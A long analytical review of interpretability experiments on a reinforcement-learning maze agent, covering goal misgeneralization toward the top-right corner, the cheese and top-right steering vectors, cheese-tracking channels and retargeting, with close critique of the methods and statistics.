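In the comments under the March post, Turner argued that the network had learned several goals that become active in different situations, and that no single one of them needs to maximise reward. He reasoned that if training selected above all for behaviour that earns reward, the 5×5 agent should have learned to go to the cheese wherever it is, because reaching the top-right region earns nothing until the mouse also finds the cheese there. The agent doesn't always do this. "We looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them," Turner wrote in the same discussion.

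Another commenter doubted that anyone held the view Turner was attacking. If reward were all that counted, a network that memorised its training mazes would do as well as any other, and nobody expects that. A network could also earn full reward in training with a single strategy, heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese when it is near. The regression can't settle whether that is two goals, or one goal plus a habit of looking where the cheese usually is, because the answer depends on what "goal" means.

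A longer dispute followed the team's second round of statistics. One commenter thought the network was too weak to support conclusions about how more capable agents make decisions. The commenter predicted that a small change to its training, such as putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner of some mazes, would turn it into a pure cheese-finder that nearly always reached the cheese, wherever it was. The commenter also offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time after the same training.

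Turner replied that the network was not weak for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a version with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares sometimes went to the corner instead. He said he would be somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 passed 90%, but he agreed that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares throughout the maze had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker. Nobody in the discussion reported running either experiment.

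Turner's reply is a good answer to the objection that the network is too small or needed longer training. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the training was too narrow, which he partly accepted. Narrow training could have produced a separate tendency to go to the corner, since the agent never encountered a maze where going there was a mistake. The two sides may therefore disagree less than it seemed.

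When the mouse misses the cheese, a cheese-seeking agent that can't handle the maze should wander or get stuck, while an agent with a second goal should travel competently to some other place. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it records both as "no cheese". A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, has more direct evidence. Many channels in the last convolutional layer appear to indicate which way to go. They point to the cheese when it is in the 5×5 region, and often along the path to the top right when it is elsewhere. This suggests that the mouse travels competently to the wrong place, at least in mazes where the channels behave this way.

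The team acknowledged that even a second destination would not make shard theory the only possible description. It sketched an alternative agent with one fixed set of preferences. This agent gains more value each turn the closer it is to the top right, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, cares less about later rewards, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. It might also favour cheese that is near the corner and a short walk away. The team doubted that this account would match the data in detail, but had not checked. It also noted that statistics from a single decision square can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves through the maze. Such changes might be where an agent with several competing goals differs most from one with fixed preferences.

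## The cheese vector

The regressions relate the mouse's choices to the maze's layout but can't show what inside the network produces those choices. To study that, the team edited the network's activations while it ran and watched how the mouse's behaviour changed. They first tried subtracting a "cheese vector", an idea Turner took from earlier work on finding a "truth vector" in language models. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese.

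### Computing and applying the vector

The researchers start with two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and the mouse on its starting square in both. They run the network on each image, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second set from the first. Write A(cheese, s) for the layer's activations when the maze contains cheese and the mouse is on square s, and A(none, s) for the activations without cheese. The cheese vector is then

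v = A(cheese, start) − A(none, start)

The researchers compute v once per maze. At every later step, the network calculates the layer's activations as usual, and the researchers add α times the vector before the remaining layers run:

A′(cheese, s) = A(cheese, s) + α·v

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. Mini and colleagues tried other values, but these two worked best.

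Turner illustrates the method with an imaginary layer with only two activations. Suppose they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the mouse later reaches a square where the activations would normally be (0, 0), the researchers subtract the vector and pass (−1, −1) to the rest of the network.

The real vector has one number for each of the 32,768 activations at the layer the team studied. It stays the same wherever the mouse goes, so the edit works like an extra bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its result for every input. The network had never encountered this constant in training, so the edit could easily have made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

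### Why this is more than deleting the cheese

On the starting square, the edit's effect follows from arithmetic. Subtracting the difference that the cheese makes from the activations with cheese gives the activations without cheese. In the example, (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), so the later layers receive the same input as they would if the maze had no cheese.

Elsewhere, the sum need not come out this way, because the researchers computed the vector with the mouse at the start. Let D(s) be the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is on square s. The cheese vector is D(start), so subtracting it leaves

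A(none, s) + D(s) − D(start)

This equals the activations without cheese only if the cheese makes the same difference wherever the mouse is. The mouse is also part of the image, so an activation that depends on both the mouse and the cheese could make the two differ.

The network's architecture limits how much D(s) and D(start) can differ, because each activation up to this layer depends on only part of the image. According to the team, cheese in the top-left corner of the image can affect 25 of the 256 positions in a channel, and cheese in the middle can affect 100, a 10×10 block. If the mouse affects a block of similar size, the two blocks stop overlapping once the mouse and the cheese are about 16 squares apart, horizontally or vertically. When both the mouse's current square and its starting square are that far from the cheese, D(s) and D(start) must be equal, so the edit is exactly the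 same as deleting the cheese. This equality is less certain at shorter distances, which include every square of a small maze.

Turner explains that the team subtracted the vector at every available layer and kept the one that "seemed interesting". The effect at that layer is too large for this choice to have created it, but we shouldn't conclude that the network handles cheese mainly at its halfway point. One reader expected subtraction to work at almost any layer before the network starts planning its moves, because at the input it would erase the cheese from the picture. Turner later recalled that the other layers had not given good results, though he hadn't checked recently.

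The reader's argument seems right for the early layers. Activations there depend on smaller patches of the image, so subtraction should come even closer to deleting the cheese. The subtraction could fail inside a residual unit, where some information about the cheese bypasses the edit. Otherwise, Turner may have misremembered, or the team may have been looking for something other than a mouse that ignores cheese.

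### The test on 100 mazes

Across the mazes with seeds 0 to 99, the edit lowered the median probability of taking the cheese branch from 0.81 to 0.03. The corner branch became substantially more likely, while the probability of doing anything else, such as staying put or turning back, hardly changed. The edit noticeably raised the probability of going towards the cheese only in seed 16, by 0.005.

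So the edit changed the mouse's direction without making it wander or freeze. But this result is weaker evidence that the mouse was now heading for the corner. At a fork, the mouse can usually go back, take the branch to the cheese, or take the branch to the corner. If it stops taking the cheese branch and doesn't turn back or stand still, it has to take the corner branch, wherever it is heading. A mouse heading for the middle of the right-hand side would often produce the same numbers.

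It would also help to know how often the mouse takes each branch in the same 100 mazes when the researchers remove the cheese from the image. If the median were again about 0.03, subtracting the vector would be no more effective than hiding the cheese, whereas a median of 0.10 would mean that subtraction had an additional effect, such as pushing the mouse away. Mini and colleagues compare the two conditions by drawing vector fields for individual mazes, but they don't report the median for all 100 with the cheese removed.

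### Controls and transfer

The team worried that any large disturbance might reduce cheese-seeking. To check, they added random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector to the same layer. The mouse's policy became incoherent, with small arrows pointing in no consistent direction. This rules out the simplest version of the worry, since the mouse can still navigate with the cheese vector applied.

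The control may have been too disruptive, though. Cheese affects at most about 100 of the 256 positions in each channel, so most of the cheese vector is zeros. If the random numbers filled the whole layer, they changed far more of it than the cheese vector did.

A failed experiment provides a better control. When the researchers took the cheese vector from seed 0 and subtracted it in seed 3, it had no effect, and the mouse still navigated normally and responded to the cheese. The vector had realistic values in a realistic pattern, but it came from a maze with the cheese in a different place. A cheese vector therefore has to match the maze in some way for subtracting it to reduce cheese-seeking.

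For a cheese vector to transfer between mazes, the cheese must be in a similar place in both. Seeds 0 and 795 have different layouts and wall colours, but their cheese is in the same place in the image. The vector from seed 0 also made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, although that cheese already attracted the mouse only weakly. The team found that vectors often transferred when the cheese was within two squares of its original position, both horizontally and vertically. Mini and colleagues call this finding qualitative and don't report how often transfer worked at each distance.

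A tolerance of about two squares makes sense given the layer's resolution, since one position in a channel covers about 1.6 squares of the maze. Moving the cheese by two squares shifts its pattern of activations by little more than one position, so the old vector still overlaps much of the new pattern.

### From motivation to local blindness

The team first hypothesized that the vector represented a "global cheese motivation", a general desire for cheese whose strength they could turn up or down. This was a natural hypothesis for a project based on shard theory. It predicted that if subtracting the vector reduced the motivation, adding it would make the mouse seek cheese more.

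Adding the vector hardly changed the probabilities at the decision square. The mouse already chose the cheese branch most of the time, so many mazes left little room for an increase. But the median probability was 0.81, so half of the mazes were at or below that level, and a stronger general desire for cheese should have been visible in some of them. The failed transfer from seed 0 to seed 3 is also hard to explain if the vector controls a general motivation, because such a motivation shouldn't depend on where the cheese is.

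Grietzer suggested a different interpretation, referred to here as the local-blindness hypothesis. Subtracting the cheese vector may stop the network from detecting cheese at one location, and adding it may strengthen the signal that cheese is there. If the network already detects the cheese clearly, a stronger signal may change nothing.

The hypothesis explains why addition had no effect, but this is only weak support because the team already knew that result when Grietzer proposed the hypothesis. It also predicted that a vector would transfer between mazes with cheese in the same place, even if their walls differed. That prediction could have been wrong, but the experiment with seeds 0 and 795 matched it.

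A stricter test compares the original network in a maze without cheese to the edited network in the same maze with cheese. If subtraction only stops the network from detecting the cheese, the two vector fields should be identical. Mini and colleagues found that they essentially were in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. They conclude that hiding the cheese is "an important approximation" to what the vector does but "not the whole story". They say that such mismatches occur in a few mazes, but don't give a rate.

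Seed 7 is a U-shaped maze. If it is as small as that shape suggests, the mouse is always close to the cheese and many activations depend on both, which is when D(s) is most likely to differ from D(start). The mismatch could therefore come from computing the vector at the starting square, and need not mean that the vector also carries some motivation. Computing a new vector for each square the mouse visits would not test this, because that is the same as deleting the cheese, so the result is guaranteed. A more useful test would be whether the two vector fields differ more as the mouse approaches the cheese.

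The effect of adding the cheese vector remains partly unexplained. Turner found that adding it did increase cheese-seeking in the 6×6 network in seed 0. If the 5×5 network doesn't respond because it already detects the cheese clearly, the 6×6 network must detect the cheese less clearly or respond to it differently, and nobody has shown either. Turner still listed why adding the vector had failed among his open puzzles after the team adopted the blindness interpretation.

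### What blindness would mean for the search for goals

If the vector works by hiding the cheese, it reveals less about the mouse's goals than the first interpretation suggested. A person who can't see a cake won't walk over to it, but we can't learn from this where in her brain the desire for cake is. The experiment shows that the network's behaviour depends on information about the cheese at this layer, but it doesn't distinguish a representation of the cheese's location from whatever makes the mouse go there.

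A reader raised the same issue in a comment on the March post by Mini and colleagues, asking why the team described one of the channels found with the help of the vector as part of a motivation instead of a belief about where the cheese is. Grietzer replied that different channels encoding the cheese's location seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He called each channel "a perceptual gate" to one of these computations. This would tie perception and motivation closely together, but the cheese vector doesn't test the claim, which is about what later layers do with the information.

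Part of the disagreement is about words. Turner takes "wants X" to mean roughly that something influences the policy to steer towards X in certain contexts. By this definition, a signal about the cheese's location can be part of wanting cheese, because changing it changes where the mouse goes. The definition works for a maze but is less helpful for removing an unwanted goal from a system. If the system has only stopped detecting the goal's object, it could pursue the goal again when the object appears somewhere else. In a small example of this, the vector from seed 0 failed to transfer to seed 3, where the mouse still sought cheese outside the area the vector covered.

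The distinction also affects how much the maze result supports Turner's larger idea, the "algebraic value-editing conjecture". Under this conjecture, adding or subtracting simple differences in activations can deeply change many properties of a model, including ones like niceness, without retraining it. Early in the project, after seeing the vector work in only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% probability that the method could quickly change the values of language models, so his confidence did not come only from hindsight. In 2024 he called the conjecture his most successful prediction because of later work on language models. But if the cheese vector mostly hides cheese, the maze experiment showed that the method could edit perception and was weaker evidence that it could edit values.

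How well the method works may also depend on the network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later studied an agent trained on Heist, a Procgen game with keys and a gem, and reported that steering it towards or away from an object in this way worked much less well than adding one constant to every activation in a layer. The paper also warns that an edit can reliably change behaviour through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

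### What the team needed to know beforehand

Compared with the team's other main results, the cheese vector depended relatively little on prior knowledge. To create the contrast pair, the team needed to know only that the cheese was rewarded, and perhaps not even that. An image of the maze contains walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese, so an investigator who knew nothing about the training would probably soon try removing the cheese. The team didn't need to know about the corner proxy to compute the vector, subtract it, or discover that the mouse then ignored the cheese.

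The team relied on the corner when measuring and describing the result. They evaluated the edit at the decision square, which is defined in terms of the corner. They summarised the outcome by saying that the agent heads for the top-right region, the historical location of the cheese, but in seed 0 the mouse stops well short of that region. They could have measured the result without relying on the corner by recording the square where the mouse ended up in each of the 100 mazes.

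Such a record might have pointed an uninformed investigator towards the top right, because a mouse that ignores cheese but still travels competently must be following something else. But if subtracting the vector is nearly equivalent to hiding the cheese, she could have learned much the same by deleting the cheese from the image and watching where the mouse went. The vector shows that researchers can control the mouse's response to cheese from inside the network, but it reveals little more about the other goal than this behavioural test would.

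The team deserves credit for how it handled its own hypothesis. Global motivation was the more exciting interpretation and fitted shard theory well, but the researchers tested a prediction that could disprove it, reported that the prediction failed, and adopted a less dramatic explanation proposed within the team. They then looked for exceptions to that explanation and published one, seed 7. They had taken much longer to change their minds about the mazes where the mouse settled below the corner.

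One likely reason is that the motivation hypothesis led to a specific prediction that the team could test across 100 mazes. Adding the vector did almost nothing across the whole set, so the researchers couldn't dismiss the result as a few odd cases. They had made no comparable prediction about the corner. Even with the cheese vector, the change was not complete, as Turner was still calling both edits "motivational vectors" later in March, in his post on the top-right vector.

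## The channels that track the cheese

The cheese vector changes thousands of activations at once, so it doesn't show which of them the network relies on. Turner's team had the vector early in the project but was frustrated that it gave them no finer control than making the mouse ignore cheese, so they began looking at individual channels. The channels gave them their most detailed picture of how the network handles cheese, but they got no comparable picture for the corner.

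### Leafing through the channels

The search relied on two tools. Ulisse Mini built a graphical maze editor, and Turner built a viewer that redraws the network's activations whenever someone changes the maze. A researcher could move the cheese and see at once which activations moved with it.

Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected. In channel 55, he saw positive numbers where the cheese was, typically around 0.6, and numbers of about −0.2 elsewhere. He then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less likely to head for the cheese, and the rest of its behaviour stayed the same.

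Turner and Grietzer then inspected all 128 channels at this layer. They picked out eleven whose positive values visibly followed the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues call these the cheese-tracking channels.

The network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a channel that responds to the cheese in one place will respond to it almost anywhere. This makes it less surprising that the values follow the cheese. It is more informative that about one channel in twelve still responds visibly to the cheese halfway through the network. Finding out whether the later layers use this response required experiments.

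The team chose the channels by eye and gives no numerical threshold for "tracking". A person could easily miss a channel with a faint response this way. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also inspected channels by eye in one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. At the layer they viewed in the second block, they found none that responded only at the cheese. This doesn't contradict the list of eleven, since they may have looked at a different layer or network, but it suggests that the result depends on where and how people look.

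### Swapping in activations from another maze

The team hypothesised that the eleven channels affect the mouse only by passing on the cheese's position in the image, while the other 117 could depend on anything. If so, the eleven channels' activations should be interchangeable between two mazes with cheese in the same place, even if all the walls differ.

The researchers test this by resampling. They run the network on a second maze and save the activations of the eleven channels. Then they run it on the original maze, replacing those channels' activations with the saved values before the remaining layers run. The idea comes from causal scrubbing, which tests a claim about what a part of a network computes by randomising everything that should be irrelevant if the claim is true.

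Mini and colleagues did this for 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Similar figures would have counted against the hypothesis. But the 11% means the hypothesis isn't exactly right, and the team concluded that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something besides the cheese's location. They report no figure for randomly chosen channels on this measure, so we can't tell whether 11% is unusual.

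The channels could indicate where the cheese is even though the most probable action changed in only 40% of cases. A new location changes that action only if it makes the mouse prefer a different branch, so the action should stay the same if the mouse was already ignoring the cheese or if the new location is down the same branch. The other 117 channels may also still carry some information about the real cheese.

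The mouse's target after the swap is harder to identify. According to Mini and colleagues, "the network behaves as if the cheese were at that location". In their appendix, the examples with relocated cheese use activations from mazes with cheese at the top right or the bottom right. The mouse goes to the top right with the top-right activations, and usually does so with the bottom-right activations too. A mouse that had simply lost track of the cheese would also head for the top right in both cases. These examples are good evidence that the real cheese attracts the mouse partly through these channels, but they don't establish that the channels can send the mouse to a new place.

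### Why the average effect was weaker than expected

The team also measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities on average across every free square of 30 mazes. As a control, it resampled eleven randomly chosen channels outside the list. It made the same comparison for channel 55 alone and for channel 52, which it picked at random.

| Channels replaced | Second maze has cheese in the same place | Second maze has cheese in a random place |
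|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's location matters for the eleven channels and makes almost no difference for the others. It was plausible in advance that most channels at this layer would depend on the location, because cheese was the only source of reward in training.

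Turner still found the results weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. If the eleven channels carried only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze with cheese in the same place should have changed almost nothing. The change was 0.88%, which is 70% of the change when the other maze had cheese in a random place. It was also larger than either figure for the control channels, about which the team had made no claim.

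The team suspected that it had selected unusually influential channels. Grietzer had started with channels that the cheese vector affected, and people tend to notice channels with strong patterns. Replacing such channels may disturb the network more than replacing ordinary ones, regardless of what they encode. The small effect of channel 52 fits this explanation, although a single channel is weak evidence.

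Selection can explain why the figure is higher than for the control channels, but not why it is so far above zero. If a channel depended only on the cheese's position, its activations would be the same in both mazes, and swapping them would have no effect, however influential the channel was. The eleven channels must therefore carry other information too. A fairer control would be a set of channels that disturb behaviour as much as the eleven do when researchers replace their activations with those from a random maze. The researchers could then test whether matching the cheese's position reduces the disturbance more for the eleven than for the control set.

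The team acknowledged a weakness in the measure. In a maze with 100 free squares, completely reversing the mouse's choice at one fork changes the average by 1%. Shifting the probabilities by one percentage point on every square has the same effect on the average, but would hardly affect where the mouse goes. A commenter on the March post suggested comparing how much time the mouse would spend on each square in the long run. This would give a reversed fork much more weight and also show where the mouse settles.

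The procedure may also have weakened the effect. Mini and colleagues describe generating new mazes separately for each channel. If they did so, the eleven channels could have indicated eleven different cheese locations in the random condition, instead of all indicating the same one.

### Moving the mouse with one number

Turner's hunch that he could move the mouse by moving the positive numbers in channel 55 led to a technique called retargeting. The researchers choose a target square and find the matching position in the channel's 16×16 grid. At every step, they set the activation there to +5.5 and let the network finish its calculation. Although the edit changes only one activation, the mouse often goes to the target and ignores the real cheese. Some of the targets it reached were well away from the top-right corner, unlike those in the resampling examples.

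The mouse usually still found its way through the maze when an edit put cheese on the left in channel 55 while channel 88 still showed it on the right. This conflict could have badly disrupted the mouse's navigation, because the cheese was always near the top right in training and the network might have used it to work out where the top right was.

The team next set every value in the channel to −0.2 except the one large positive value. This retargeted the mouse about as well. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had erased the channel's response to it. The positive spot therefore seems to matter much more than the pattern of negative values around it.

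The cheese-tracking channels are not interchangeable, however. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Mini used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently.

Retargeting also fails fairly often. The March post shows the results of editing all eleven channels in the first three mazes the team generated at random, and in one of them the team couldn't retarget the mouse. In seed 0, retargeting with channel 55 worked reliably in the top half of the maze but less well in the bottom half. The team had tuned the strength of the edit by hand on that maze.

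A value of +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal activation at the cheese. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports similar edits in Heist, most of which worked only with values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Its warning that such edits may work through unusual mechanisms therefore applies to the maze too. Resampling uses only values from real mazes, so the two experiments make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

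### How well retargeting works

For the October paper, the team measured retargeting across whole mazes. It removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes, targeted each free square in turn, and calculated how strongly the edited network favoured the shortest path from the start to that square. If the probabilities of the correct moves along the path are p₁ to pₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

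score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Mini and colleagues call this the normalized path probability. Suppose a path has three steps, and the network gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The chance of making all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the cube root of 0.36 is about 0.71. Without the root, a distant square would score lower than a near one even if the network gave every step on both paths the same probability.

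The score averages over the steps of a path, so it is not a success rate and can hide a failure at an important fork, especially on longer paths. For example, a ten-step path might have nine correct moves with a probability of 0.95 each, while the correct move at the one important fork has a probability of only 0.05. The score is again about 0.71, although the mouse fails to take the correct branch 95% of the time.

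In 13×13 mazes, the average score over all free squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when the team edited all eleven channels, with a strength of only +1.0 in each. The difference compounds with each step, so on a ten-step path with those scores, the mouse would have a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target after the first edit and a 2.6% chance after the second. It could reach the target more often than that, because the score ignores any route on which the mouse makes a mistake and corrects it.

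Retargeting works best near the path from the start to the top-right corner. With an edit to seven of the eleven channels, scores fell from about 0.9 on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. Part of this decline occurs because the mouse rarely goes to those squares even without the edit. To allow for this, Mini and colleagues divided each score by the score for the same square without the edit. The average ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit made even remote squares more likely destinations, though they often remained unlikely.

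Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The team concluded that the network must have other cheese-tracking circuits that they had not found. A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together perform a task. Their conclusion is plausible, and it would help explain why setting channel 55 to zero had only a small effect.

But the edits also imitate cheese only crudely. Real cheese can affect up to 100 positions in each channel, while the edit sets one position per channel to the same arbitrary value. This difference could explain some or all of the gap. To test this, the team could place cheese on the target square, save the activations of the eleven channels, and insert them while the network runs on the same maze without cheese. If the mouse then went to the target as often as it does for real cheese, there would be little reason to think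 that important channels were missing. Any remaining gap would measure what other channels contribute.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

A reader asked why channel 55 was considered part of a motivation rather than a belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's beliefs about the maze but needn't change its desire for cheese, so a channel that changes whenever the cheese moves looks more like part of a belief.

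Turner replied that, under his broad definition of wanting, you change the agent's motivation when you change where it "thinks" the cheese is. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that don't look like motivations, so people who look closely at one of them will always be tempted to ask where the real motivation is.

A follow-up commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simple operations, but argued that the distinction between beliefs and motivations still matters for control. In a maze, a false belief about the cheese has a predictable effect. But a more intelligent agent might make complicated plans, and nobody could reliably work out which false belief would make it pet all the cats in its environment, for example. Editing whatever plays the role of its values might allow that kind of control. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not scale to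 such agents, and said he was more interested in how training produces motivations than in retargeting advanced systems.

The experiments fit the belief interpretation better. Mini and colleagues observe that the retargeted mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, just as the ordinary mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. If the large positive value represented a strong desire to reach a location, it's unclear why the mouse would be so much less likely to go to the bottom right. The pattern makes more sense if the edited value represents the presence of cheese at a location, and later layers determine whether the mouse pursues it. Channel 42 complicates this account because its more local effect suggests that part of that decision has already been computed by this layer, or that later layers use each channel's output differently.

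The network's estimate of future reward could provide another test. Placing the false cheese close to the mouse should raise the estimate if the edit creates something like a belief that cheese is nearby, but the estimate needn't change if the edit only pulls the mouse in some direction.

The team did not find what makes the mouse pursue cheese near the corner and often ignore it elsewhere.

### No matching search for the corner

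To find the cheese-tracking channels, the researchers moved the cheese and looked for activations that moved with it. Neither the March post nor the October paper reports a similar search for channels that track the top-right corner. The team may have tried one without publishing it, but the paper claims only to have identified "circuits within the network that correspond to one of these goals", the cheese. The evidence for a corner-seeking circuit in this network is the mouse's behaviour and a steering direction, the top-right vector, rather than a list of channels like the eleven for cheese.

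One reason may be that the corner is much harder to look for. Cheese is a small object with its own colour, and the maze editor can put it anywhere or remove it. The corner is the place where the corridors stop, so a channel could detect it only from the surrounding walls or the edge of the image. Researchers can still move the corner by changing the size of the maze, because the padding around smaller mazes puts their top-right square in a different part of the image. The team could have done this and looked for a patch of positive values that followed the square.

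Such a search would need careful controls. Trim and Grayston found several channels with high activations near the top-right corner of a maze, but the mouse was standing there. They reasonably interpreted these channels as detecting the mouse, though one image isn't enough to distinguish a channel that tracks the mouse from one that tracks the corner.

The corner goal may also have no channels of its own. In Heist, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that the network used the same channels for all three keys and the gem, with a different level of activation for each. Strongly negative values marked the areas the agent still had to visit. That network is smaller and plays a different game, but the result shows that a network can represent a target without a patch of positive activation that follows it. People looking for such a patch at the corner could miss this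 kind of representation.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes the nearest thing to a corner channel, in the last convolutional layer, much later in the network. The paper compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations differed strongly between the two mazes, and high values mean roughly "go up". Channel 73 plays the same role for "go right".

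The author then collected 1,000 decision squares in large mazes where the cheese was outside the 5×5 region and channel 121 was high. The path up led to the corner in 61% of them and to the cheese in 39%. The mouse's most probable move was up in 95% of the squares. To test whether the channel caused this, the author set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit.

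This is good evidence that channel 121 helps to draw the mouse away from the cheese. But the channel signals a direction, so it also takes the mouse to the cheese when the cheese is up. A network with separate channels for "up" and "right" could bring the mouse to the top right of most mazes without representing the corner anywhere. It might also leave the mouse stuck halfway up the right-hand side, as in seed 0. The author found channel 121 by changing the route to the cheese, so even here the author started from the cheese and came across the corner by accident.

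## The top-right vector

The team made the cheese vector by removing the cheese from the maze, but they couldn't remove the corner in the same way. After earlier failures that he mentions only briefly, Turner found an edit that draws the mouse to the top-right corner.

### From failed searches to a first-try success

In January 2023, when the cheese vector was new, Turner looked for other vectors that would change the mouse's behaviour and found none. Lisa Thiergart, who helped organise the project, separately analysed the mouse's tendency to go to the top right and searched for a top-right vector, apparently without success.

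Grietzer found a useful clue by watching the mouse, which was more likely to go to the top right when the top-rightmost square it could reach was closer to the absolute top-right.

A few weeks before he published the result, Turner told the team how well he expected such vectors to work in language models. A colleague objected that if the method was so general, the maze should have yielded more than one vector. Turner agreed and decided he would become a lot more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He thought for five minutes and sketched a contrast pair based on Grietzer's observation. He gave a 30% chance that the first thing he tried would work, and it worked.

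So Turner had decided beforehand what a failure would mean, which is close to making the conditional predictions a commenter had asked for. He didn't define success, but the mouse's behaviour changed enough that the omission hardly matters.

### Computing the vector

The contrast pair consists of a maze and a copy in which an extra path leads to the extreme top-right. The mouse is on its starting square in both, and the cheese stays where it was. If A(path, start) and A(original, start) are the activations with and without the extra path, the top-right vector is

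v = A(path, start) − A(original, start)

The researchers add α times this vector at every step, at the same layer as the cheese vector.

The mouse must be able to reach the newly opened square. Turner found that opening an isolated square at the extreme top-right doesn't work.

It is unclear where the extra path runs. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the top-right square of a generated maze is always open. Since an ordinary maze already has a route to its own corner, the extra path probably extends into the solid wall that pads smaller mazes. But Mini and colleagues say the procedure works for any maze, and a full-size 25×25 maze has no padding to open. If the path runs through padding, the network never saw anything like it in training. Grietzer's observation may also be partly about size, because in ordinary mazes the top-right square gets closer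 to the image's corner only as the maze grows.

The October paper defines the vector in two ways. In the main text, Mini and colleagues subtract the activations for the maze with the path from those for the original maze, and they remove the cheese from the maze with the path. In the appendix they subtract in the other order, as Turner does in his post. The definition above follows the post and the appendix, because it fits the reported results. The formula in the main text can be split into two parts:

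A(original, cheese) − A(path, no cheese) = [A(original, cheese) − A(original, no cheese)] − [A(path, no cheese) − A(original, no cheese)]

The first bracket is the cheese vector and the second is a top-right vector, so adding the expression would add the cheese vector and subtract the top-right vector. The team found that neither edit does much by itself, so adding the expression should do little, while subtracting it should have a strong effect. Mini and colleagues report the reverse, so the order of subtraction in the main text is almost certainly a mistake.

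The missing cheese could matter more. If the order is a slip but the researchers did remove the cheese from the maze with the path when they tested 100 mazes, adding the vector would also have subtracted the cheese vector, which by itself makes the mouse take the corner branch more often. Turner's post rules this out for his own examples, but the paper doesn't rule it out for the 100-maze test.

### What the vector does to the mouse

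In seed 0, where the mouse normally settles well below the top-right corner, adding the vector with α = 1 sends it to the corner. In seed 22, the mouse had been heading for a dead end, and the vector redirects it towards the top right. In seed 2, the vector makes the mouse much more likely to go to the corner. Turner found no effect in seed 1, a 3×3 maze. He says that the vector usually has less effect in smaller mazes and that the mouse is also harder to retarget in them, but he doesn't know why.

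Mini and colleagues measured the probability, across 100 mazes, that the mouse takes the first step towards the corner at the decision square. Adding the vector raised this probability. They call the effect strong and plot it, but give no medians in the text. As with the cheese vector, this first step doesn't show where the mouse ends up, so the vector fields for single mazes are better evidence of its destination.

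As with the cheese vector, part of the result follows from arithmetic. On the starting square, adding the vector with α = 1 gives exactly the activations for a maze that has the extra path. Grietzer had already seen that the mouse goes to the top right more often in such mazes. In large mazes, the same should hold on other squares far from the path. Someone who had worked this out might have given the first attempt better odds than 30%. The same arithmetic implies that in seed 1, where the vector has no effect, actually opening the path would not change the mouse's first move either.

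Near the corner there is no such guarantee, and in seed 0 most of the vector's effect is in the upper right part of the maze. Researchers could measure how much the vector does beyond imitating the path by comparing the edited mouse in ordinary mazes with the unedited mouse in mazes where the path is really open. Turner shows an example of the unedited mouse responding to a real path, but neither he nor Mini and colleagues report this comparison across the 100 mazes.

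The coefficient α affects the mouse's behaviour less than the arithmetic might suggest. In seed 0, α = 0.5 has minor effects and α = 1 strongly attracts the mouse to the corner. At α = 5, the mouse still goes up the rightmost column instead of down. Turner uses α = 10 and α = 20 to show how too large a coefficient ruins the mouse's behaviour, but 20 looks worse than 10. At 10, the mouse is still more likely to go up the rightmost column, and elsewhere in the post he calls the behaviour at this strength "roughly reasonable". At 20, the mouse becomes much more likely to move down or left wherever it is. Mini and colleagues tried to find a better coefficient than 1 and saw no appreciable difference. Their result doesn't fit well with Turner's claim that people can increase or decrease the attraction by choosing a coefficient.

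Subtracting the vector has almost no effect in seeds 0 and 2, and across the 100 mazes it doesn't make the mouse less likely to take the corner branch. This surprised the team. But the probability had limited room to fall, because the unedited mouse takes the cheese branch with a median probability of 0.81, which leaves 0.19 or less for the corner branch in half of the mazes.

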